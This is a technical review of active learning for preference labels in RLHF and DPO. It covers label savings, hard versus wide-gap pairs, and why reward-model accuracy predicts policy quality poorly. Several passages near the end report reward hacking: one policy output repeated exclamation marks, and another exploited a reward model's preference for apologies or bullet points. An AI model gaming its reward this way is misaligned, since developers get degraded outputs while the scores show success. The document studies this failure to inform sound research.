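In theory, a learner that chooses which pairs to label can avoid most of the labels it would otherwise need. Two tests of this with language models got very different results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method trained on 200,000.

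| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Training method | Online DPO, without a separate reward model | Online RLHF with a reward model |
| Pairs the rule selects | Largest estimated margin | Most disagreement among 100 reward estimates |
| Main comparison | Random pairs from the same model | Offline RLHF |
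| Source of labels | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Simulator that follows the BTL model |

The results are compatible, because the two teams tested different rules against different alternatives. Neither team collected new human labels.

### A rule that did no better than random

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, gives each response an implicit reward,

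β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. DPO fits these implicit rewards to the labels with the usual logistic loss. In online DPO, the current model generates the pairs, so they change as training proceeds.

Oh and colleagues tested an active rule that first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses vary most, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They compared it with random selection using the same number of labels. They trained four models on three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following), used AI judges to label the pairs, and ran each combination three times. Their main measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained model to its starting version.

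Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six that used a GPT-5 model as the judge. In one of those six, the win rates were 85% for random and 66% for active selection, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. In another, the model trained with active selection won only 49% of comparisons with its starting version, so the labels had not improved it.

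A high win rate can also be misleading. In one run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing while the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection hardly changed it. They suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings like this one.

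The evidence for that is thin. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, which is about what a single collapsed run would produce. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. Collapse may be less common with the active rule, but the rule doesn't reliably prevent it.

The rule is also slow. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

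These results provide little evidence about the theory of near-ties, because the rule selects almost the opposite of the pairs that Zhao and Jun recommend. Labels on pairs with a large margin add little information unless the model's estimates are badly wrong. The rule also can't distinguish between pairs at the start of training, when π equals π_ref and every implicit reward is zero. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

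### A tenfold gain with several causes

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, with one label for each. To simulate annotators, they used a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Its scores determine the label probabilities through the BTL model.

Their learner updates its reward model and its policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. One hundred small networks, all attached to the same reward model, each predict the probability that the first response in a pair will be preferred. The learner requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

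This rule avoids pairs with an obvious winner, because all the networks predict a probability near 0 or 1. It also avoids well-established ties, where they all predict about one half. For small uncertainties, the variance of the predicted probability is roughly σ′(x)² times the variance of the predicted reward difference x. If x is equally uncertain for both, a pair with a predicted difference of 5 scores about 1/1,400 as high as a near-tie. So the rule is much closer to Zhao and Jun's than to the one Oh and colleagues tested.

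The tenfold gain is relative to offline RLHF, in which all the labelled pairs come from the starting model. The new method differs mainly in that it updates online, chooses which pairs to have labelled, and adds what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge.

The nudge is a small positive constant added to the training signal for both responses in a pair, and it has nothing to do with choosing labels. The signal determines how much more or less likely the policy becomes to give a response. Before the nudge is added, it equals the response's predicted chance of beating the other one, minus one half, so the two responses get equal and opposite signals. Without the nudge, the win rate in online training eventually collapsed. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, but the results were worse.

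Updating online can also save labels without any clever selection, because an improving model produces better responses to compare.

To measure the effect of choosing pairs, the right comparison is with another of their baselines, which also updates online and uses the nudge but picks two of the 16 responses at random. The remaining difference is almost entirely the selection rule. (The active version also has a slightly larger output network, but adding one didn't improve the other methods.)

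Active selection also does better in this comparison. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, likewise concludes that online updates help but don't close the gap. But Asghari and colleagues show the comparison only as curves and don't state how many labels active selection saves by itself. Since random online selection already does better than offline training, active selection must account for less than the full tenfold gain.

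They also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. To get this figure, they fit the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The offline data stop at about 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000.

The thousandfold gain projected at one million labels is a guess about what happens far outside the data, and it is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the new method grows as a power of the number the new method uses. The tenfold gain measured at 20,000 labels and the thousandfold gain projected at one million imply a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold.

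The measurement is limited because the same simulator supplies the labels and evaluates the final model. Its choices also follow the BTL model exactly, with one reward function for everyone. Real annotators may disagree for lasting reasons, which could make some pairs look informative even though more labels would not resolve the disagreement. Asghari and colleagues also say they don't give enough detail to reproduce the results. They say earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

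### The best pairs depend on what the labels train

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses. They had 30 open-weight models answer about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each rule selected two responses per prompt, and in most cases a large language model judged which was better. They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO.

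The table shows the improvement over the untrained model for six of the rules. The DPO scores are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2. All scores run from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| How the rule chooses a pair | Gain with DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
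| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that each may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One likely good and one likely bad response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response against a 0.6-billion one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The rule in the third row comes from the theory of dueling bandits, where the aim is low regret. It finds good responses but then compares them with each other, so the resulting pairs give DPO little contrast to learn from. The rule does worse than random for both purposes. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that minimising regret or uncertainty is "misaligned with the goal of preference data generation".

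The rule in the last row uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Yet it gives the best DPO result, so much of what DPO gains from wide-gap pairs doesn't depend on preference labels. The same pairs make a poor training set for a reward model, probably because they always come from the same two models. The result is also specific to DPO, since the rule did much worse with two alternative training methods, IPO and SimPO.

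The savings were also smaller for reward models than for DPO. With the two wide-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better DPO results than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Reward models, which are the subject of this report, needed about 40,000 labels to match the original dataset, a saving of only a third.

Two responses of very different quality probably differ in many of their features, and a larger feature difference makes a label more informative as long as the outcome isn't nearly certain. This may be why wide gaps help a reward model despite the theoretical case for near-ties. Zhao and Jun's rule was not among the nine. Choosing the most uncertain pair, which uses the margin's size only through the predicted probabilities, did not beat random selection by more than the noise.

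Oh and colleagues also favoured wide gaps, without success. One likely reason is that they had a narrower range of responses to choose from. Thirty models of different sizes produce some excellent and some terrible answers, so a rule can find real gaps. Sixteen or fewer answers from one model tend to be much more alike, so a large estimated gap between them may be mostly error. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

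### Smaller tests, with and without success

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a far smaller budget of 50 labels per round, chosen from 3,000 pairs. Its rule selects the pair that differs most from those already labelled, measured by how each would change the model's weights. This is close to choosing the pair with the widest confidence interval. The method was tested on summaries and long answers with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The labels came from a reward model trained on human choices.

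Their method produced higher average rewards than random selection, but in one setting all the methods ended up about equal. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, on only 100 prompts per task.

Lin and colleagues also tested an earlier rule that, like the one in Oh and colleagues' study, favours large reward differences. It did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2. They suggest that the rule helps at first, when many confident predictions are wrong and labels can correct them, but that the labels add little later, when most confident predictions are right. This fits the BTL calculation and could explain part of Oh and colleagues' disappointing result.

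In another experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different examples and then trained each copy on three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one copy gave the lowest win rate for the other. Labels chosen to suit one model may therefore be less useful for the next, while a random sample is not tailored to either. Having to collect new labels for the next model could cancel out the saving on the first.

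Active selection has had clearer success with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of comparing two responses. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 100,000 solutions to maths problems. They requested labels only when the model's prediction for a step was uncertain or when its about 32 output networks disagreed. With half the labels, the model was as accurate as one trained on the full set and 3.3 points more accurate than one trained on a random half.

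That comparison is well controlled because both methods use the same solutions and the same source of labels. It is less relevant to human preferences. A step in a maths solution is usually either right or wrong, so one good label settles it when the model is unsure, but one label can't settle a near-tie between two essays, however good the annotator is.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports that choosing pairs with a method based on Swiss tournaments, in which each competitor faces others with similar records, worked better than choosing them at random. The advantage was significant when the labeling budget was small. This gives some support to comparing responses of similar quality, an idea also used by the algorithms that keep the number of labels needed from growing exponentially with the reward range.

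Any such method needs a decent estimate of its own uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a method that tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights. On simulated control tasks, the method used labels at least as efficiently as four standard alternatives and ran faster. It is an open question whether the same approach works for language models.

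Researchers who comment on the theory mostly criticise its assumptions. Lin and colleagues object that methods with guarantees tend to require linear rewards, and they blame this assumption for the uneven results they got with Das and colleagues' width-based method. But they derive their own rule from another theoretical bound, so they aren't rejecting theory altogether. None of these experiments tests whether the number of labels saved agrees with an instance-dependent bound.

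### Do difficult pairs help or harm?

If near-ties are the most useful pairs to label, training on them should help. Several experiments with DPO find the reverse.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. They call a pair difficult if its loss is high, which happens when the trained model does not clearly favour the response labelled better. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding the difficult pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4%. Training only on the easier pairs improved the win rate on a standard benchmark by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

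To check whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, the labels on the hardest 40% were reversed, but performance still dropped. Systematic mislabelling is therefore an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't rule out random labels, because they would still be random after being reversed.

Difficult pairs did less harm to larger models. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues infer that difficult pairs require distinctions that a small model can't make. If so, the harm should be smaller still for today's largest models, although nobody has shown that the trend continues.

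Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models gave its two responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the win rate fell as the gap narrowed. About half the pairs in the two datasets they examined have a gap of less than one rating point, so discarding close pairs can remove much of the data.

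Their alternative is to use DPO on the clear pairs and then fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred response in the close ones. This did better than using DPO on all the pairs. They attribute the harm to a known problem with DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. Imitation avoids this because it only trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response.

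However, the gain from imitation doesn't show that the labels on close pairs were worth collecting. If two responses are almost equally good, either one is a reasonable example to imitate, so the gain may come almost entirely from having more good responses rather than from the labels.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite filter, keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, for both DPO and reward models. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) examines pairs on which different criteria conflict, such as when one response is more helpful and the other more honest. As these conflicts increased, DPO on the whole dataset became much worse, but filtering out the conflicting pairs kept the results stable. A single margin can therefore be small either because two responses are alike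 or because they are good in different ways.

All these filters apply to data that already have labels or ratings. They can save training time and improve the model, but they don't reduce the number of labels a developer has to collect. To reduce that number, a rule must predict which pairs will be useful before anyone judges them.

The findings also don't contradict the statistical theory of reward models, in which labels on near-ties are valid evidence. DPO must change how a model writes, which is harder, and it can fail at that even when the labels are sound. The evidence on which pairs to label for a reward model is mixed. Zhao and Jun's rule, which favours pairs where it is uncertain which response is better, beat random choice on recorded human preferences, but Melikidze and colleagues got the best results from pairs with a wide gap between the responses.

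### What a label costs

The case for active selection depends on labels being expensive. Lin and colleagues argue that human annotation typically costs far more than the computing needed to choose pairs, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in active learning to the high cost of good human annotation. Whether labels are that expensive depends on who or what provides them.

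Let c be the price of a label and k the cost of selecting one pair. If active selection needs only a fraction f of the labels, it saves money when

f · (c + k) < c.

The slow rule tested by Oh and colleagues took an extra 172 seconds per cycle. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, as the batch size suggests, that is 2.7 seconds of computing per label. Suppose an hour on the processor costs $3, so that k is about 0.2 cents. At $1 per human label, the rule would pay for itself by saving one label in 400. If an AI judge charges a tenth of a cent, the rule has to save about 70% of the labels. The twentyfold slowdown is thus a serious objection when labels come from a machine, but a minor one when they come from people. (The rule's real problem was that it saved nothing.)

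For general-purpose training, machines already provide many of the labels. A language model judged the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, and Melikidze and colleagues note that developers have used such data to train open models including Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. Developers trained Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 without a judge, using pairs of responses, one from a large model and one from a small model.

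These datasets are also smaller than the explicit worst-case bound calculated earlier, which is 2.3 million labels even with 768 features and rewards that differ by at most 1. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, the Skywork dataset 80,000 and the Tulu 3 mixture 272,000. Developers evidently train useful models with far fewer labels than the bound requires, so they can't use it to judge when they have enough.

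AI labels do not entirely remove the need for human ones. The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues and the reward model used by Lin and colleagues both learned from human choices, and any errors in these judges carry over to their labels. The question of how many human labels are enough then applies to training the judge. Once the judge exists, querying it less mainly saves computing.

That computing can still be substantial. Duan and colleagues estimate that labeling two earlier datasets for process reward models took more than 4 billion and 17 billion generated tokens. Labeling their own dataset took about a fifth of the smaller figure. Part of that reduction comes from a cheaper labeling procedure, so the controlled comparison, in which selection used half the labels, is a better measure of what selection contributed.

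Human labels are more likely to be the bottleneck in specialist fields and in languages with little training data. Melikidze and colleagues give these as reasons to reduce annotation, but their experiments use general prompts and an AI judge, and they leave datasets for expert fields to future work. Pairing a large model with a small one is also less promising in these settings, because it only works if the larger model is reliably better in the field or language concerned. For process reward models, an earlier team paid human experts to check 75,000 examples step by step.

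When some annotators know more than others, a developer can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that query the annotators whose expertise is likely to be most useful. They also describe a method that uses a D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator together.

Under the reliability model from the previous section, an expert who is twice as reliable as a generalist is worth roughly up to four times the price on near-ties. At ten times the price, the expert would have to be more than three times as reliable. But the model assumes that experts and generalists share the same underlying ranking. If generalists consistently prefer a confident but wrong medical answer, buying more of their labels only reinforces the error in the reward model.

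## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

A method that reaches a given reward model accuracy with fewer labels helps a developer only if the resulting policy is equally good. The argument for such methods therefore assumes that equally accurate reward models produce equally good policies. This assumption can fail because accuracy is an average over the responses in a dataset, while training moves the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores highest.

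As noted for fixed datasets, a policy that picks the highest-scoring response loses no more than the model's combined errors on that response and the best one. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also take account of the direction of each error. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the fitted one. The shortfall is at most

(r(best) − r̂(best)) + (r̂(chosen) − r(chosen)).

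The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best response, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. Picking the response with the highest score favours overrated responses, so the second bracket tends to be large.

Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair in their pool correctly. Doing so would rule out this problem if the pool contained every pair of responses the policy could produce, but a language model can produce far more pairs than any pool could contain.

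### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives the worst one a score of 1.1. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, it misorders only the 999 that contain this response, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Its data-weighted error on random pairs is about 0.05, half the 0.1 target used in the earlier label counts.

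A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response picks the worst one. The table shows the results of best-of-N sampling, where the policy instead draws N responses at random and returns the one with the highest score.

| Responses drawn | Average fitted score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
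| 10,000 | 1.10 | Below 0.001 |

The fitted score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about 31 draws and then falls sharply. A much less accurate model can do better. A model that reverses the order of the worst 500 responses and scores the rest perfectly is only 75% accurate, but its average true reward with 32 draws is 0.97.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helps only if it is strong enough. The optimal policy under the fitted rewards picks the bad response 2.6% of the time at a penalty strength of 0.1 (η = 10), but 88% of the time at a more typical strength of 0.02 (η = 50), where the average true reward falls to 0.12.

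Real training may stop well before it reaches that policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect policy-gradient training, the standard way of optimising a language model against a reward. The required probability falls exponentially with training time. For example, with features of length 1 and a reward error of 1, the policy stays within 0.01 of one trained without the errors for one unit of time if the affected responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. The bound is probably very conservative, but it shows that this protection weakens as training continues.

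### Why low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) concludes, according to *CriticHack* (2026), that a learned reward with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimisation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a change in distribution, since the optimised policy produces different responses from those on which the developer measured the error.

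If the policy gives no response more than C times its probability in the data, the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times its average on the data. In the example, always picking the top score makes C equal to 1,000, and the average squared error rises from 0.00121 to 1.21, the most the bound allows. For linear rewards with good coverage, the squared error on the data falls like d/n, so the number of labels needed for a given error under the policy can grow in proportion to C.

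Best-of-N sampling keeps C at or below N, so a small N is fairly safe. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gets a guarantee that does not worsen with N by using the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. But the largest error is much harder to estimate from labels, since it may occur on a response that nobody has compared.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward model errors in the high-reward region. In its analysis, a reward model that was inaccurate there could look acceptable while the policy stayed near its starting point, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further away. This is a reason to concentrate labels on the best responses instead of spreading them equally over all pairs. However, ranking the good responses correctly isn't enough if the reward model also ranks a bad one above them.

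The pattern also appears in language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised policies against imperfect reward models and scored the results with a stronger reward model, and those scores eventually fell.

The errors can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two of four training runs with a single-response reward model ended in reward hacking, and in one of them the policy answered every input with repeated exclamation marks.

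### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem, which arises even when the reward model makes no ranking errors. Policy-gradient training learns from score differences between responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by the reward variance, which is half the average squared score difference between two responses drawn from the policy.

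They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If typical score differences shrink from 1 to 0.1, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 4.6. When a policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, it therefore learns slowly even from a perfect reward model, and labels that show which of those responses is slightly better may improve it little.

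To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with each of six reward models in turn, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Five differ in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. The sixth ranks every pair correctly but shrinks the differences between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
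|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

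The negative correlations don't show that higher accuracy makes the policy worse. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates them. The disadvantage of compressed scores is also that they slow training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order matters, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

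The difference between the two accuracy columns matters more for label collection. A developer who chose among the five ordinary models by their accuracy on the dataset's responses would pick the one that is worst at ranking the policy's own responses.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Three studies from 2026 measure the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy across many reward models, and all find it weak. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried ignoring misordered pairs in which the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training won't favour that response anyway. This version of accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but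 its correlation was also below 0.4.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. Rankings by accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.26 with rankings by best-of-N results and at 0.37 with rankings after reinforcement learning. For older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results after training. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B more often made the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because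 it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can exploit a reward model that favors bullet points by adding them to bad answers.

These correlations come from reward models that differ in many ways, whereas a label bound concerns the effect of giving one model more or better labels. *CleanRM* (2026) comes closer to testing that effect. It trains reward models on one safety dataset with several methods of correcting noisy labels, then uses them to train policies. Every method gave safer policies than the uncorrected labels did. One raised an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 0.665 to 0.727 on one benchmark and from 0.287 to 0.432 on another. Improving what a reward model learns from its labels can therefore improve the policy, even though accuracy is a poor way to choose between unrelated models.

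Some errors in the reward model may even help. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the best response has reward 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on the true rewards settles on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns the best response without settling on the mediocre one first. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses with unrelated features. It's also hard to see how a developer could know which errors to leave uncorrected.

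### Collecting labels with the policy in mind

One reply is to state the guarantee for the policy itself. Chen and Tan's exponential rate bounds the policy's expected shortfall. Zhu and colleagues also bound it for their pessimistic method, which they introduced because the greedy maximum likelihood policy can fail even when the reward model fits accurately. AURORA and APPO bound regret, and Asghari and colleagues measured how the policy's win rate varies with the number of labels. None of these results depends on inferring policy quality from reward model accuracy, but the theoretical ones still assume that the true reward or preference function belongs to the fitted class.

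Another reply is to keep labelling responses from the current policy. In the example with 1,000 responses, about 100 comparisons with random opponents are enough to show that the bad response is worse than average. About one random pair in 500 includes that response, so collecting those comparisons from random pairs takes about 50,000 labels. Once optimisation has made the policy produce it 88% of the time, pairing the policy's responses with random ones takes only about 120 labels. Correcting this error may lead the policy to another one, so a single extra round of labelling might not be enough.

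*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also proposes a sampler that needs only two rounds. The sampler combines responses from the policy with a design that a developer can compute before training, so the guarantee no longer depends on how well the starting model covers good responses. The proof again assumes that the ideal policy belongs to the class being fitted.

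A developer can also weight pairs by their effect on the policy. Shi and colleagues propose judging a reward model by its squared error on pairs drawn from the policy it would produce. In the example with η = 50, the square root of this measure is about 0.5, ten times the error on random pairs. The policy a reward model would produce is unknown until the model exists, so the developer has to alternate between fitting the model and sampling from the policy.

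Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, build such a sampler for DPO. It sometimes draws both responses from the current policy π. At other times it draws one from a version of π that exaggerates its changes from the starting model, and the other from a version that partly undoes them. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that each pair appears in proportion to

π(A) · π(B) / σ′(x),

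where x is the difference between the pair's implicit rewards. Dividing by the slope σ′ compensates for the weak learning signal from one-sided pairs. Each DPO step then points in nearly the same direction as a step that increases the true objective.

This rule selects pairs with wide predicted gaps more often. When policy probabilities are equal, a pair with a predicted difference of 3 appears 5.5 times as often as a near-tie, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule would usually select the near-tie. The rules differ because this one is meant to improve the policy, while Zhao and Jun's is meant to determine the order of every pair.

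Feng and colleagues report that their method reduced annotation and computing costs by more than 40% when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in rounds. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the test could not detect over-optimisation of that model. Shi and colleagues point out that the two directions can stop matching when rewards are large or the current fit is poor. At a penalty strength of 0.1, they found that their sampler was nearly the same as drawing both responses from the current policy, so they used that simpler method in their experiments.

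### Reward models and DPO when the model class is wrong

DPO fits the policy directly, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because its policy is also the best one for its implicit reward, which can be wrong in the same way. Shi and colleagues compare the two approaches with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, judging policies by true reward minus the usual penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the ideal policy? | Result |
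|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both approaches find the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Reward-model training finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the ideal policy; reward-model training may not |
| No | No | Either can do better |

In the last case, the two approaches give equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions. DPO trained on new pairs sampled from the current policy can then produce a better policy than either, because it reduces the error on the responses that the policy generates.

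*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of the second case. Responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy picks each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and picks A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of A relative to C therefore lowers the probability of B.

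Suppose almost all the labels compare A with C. Annotators prefer A 73% of the time, and DPO raises θ to match. With β = 1, the policy then picks A 67% of the time and B, the best response, only 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85, and adding more labels in the same proportions doesn't change this. A reward model with a separate score for each response learns all three differences if B also has enough labels. Training the same restricted policy on those scores gives B a probability of 66% and raises the average reward to 2.42.

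If the three pairs had equal numbers of labels, DPO would also move towards B. So when the class is wrong, the mix of pairs affects both which policy DPO converges to and how quickly it converges. A query design that saves labels under a correct model could therefore change the final policy if the model is wrong.

The third case favours DPO. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* assumes linear rewards that differ from the true reward by a fixed amount. Its bound for reward-model training contains an extra error term proportional to this mismatch, which more labels don't reduce. A suitable penalty strength can shrink the corresponding term for DPO. This advantage requires a policy class that can express the ideal policy even though the reward class can't express the true reward.

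Shi and colleagues argue that the second case is more common, because a policy has to represent something more complicated than a reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so its choice of the first token must account for every possible continuation. In their two-token example, only k of the d weights in the first token's reward matter, but the policy's corresponding weights are dense. With the practical sparse estimator described earlier, the reward model's error is of order √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

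With 12,288 features, of which 100 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error bound is smaller than DPO's only below about 160,000 labels. Above that, the comparison is inconclusive unless the reward model is fitted with an exhaustive estimator, which is impractical. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the trained reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when labels were scarce.
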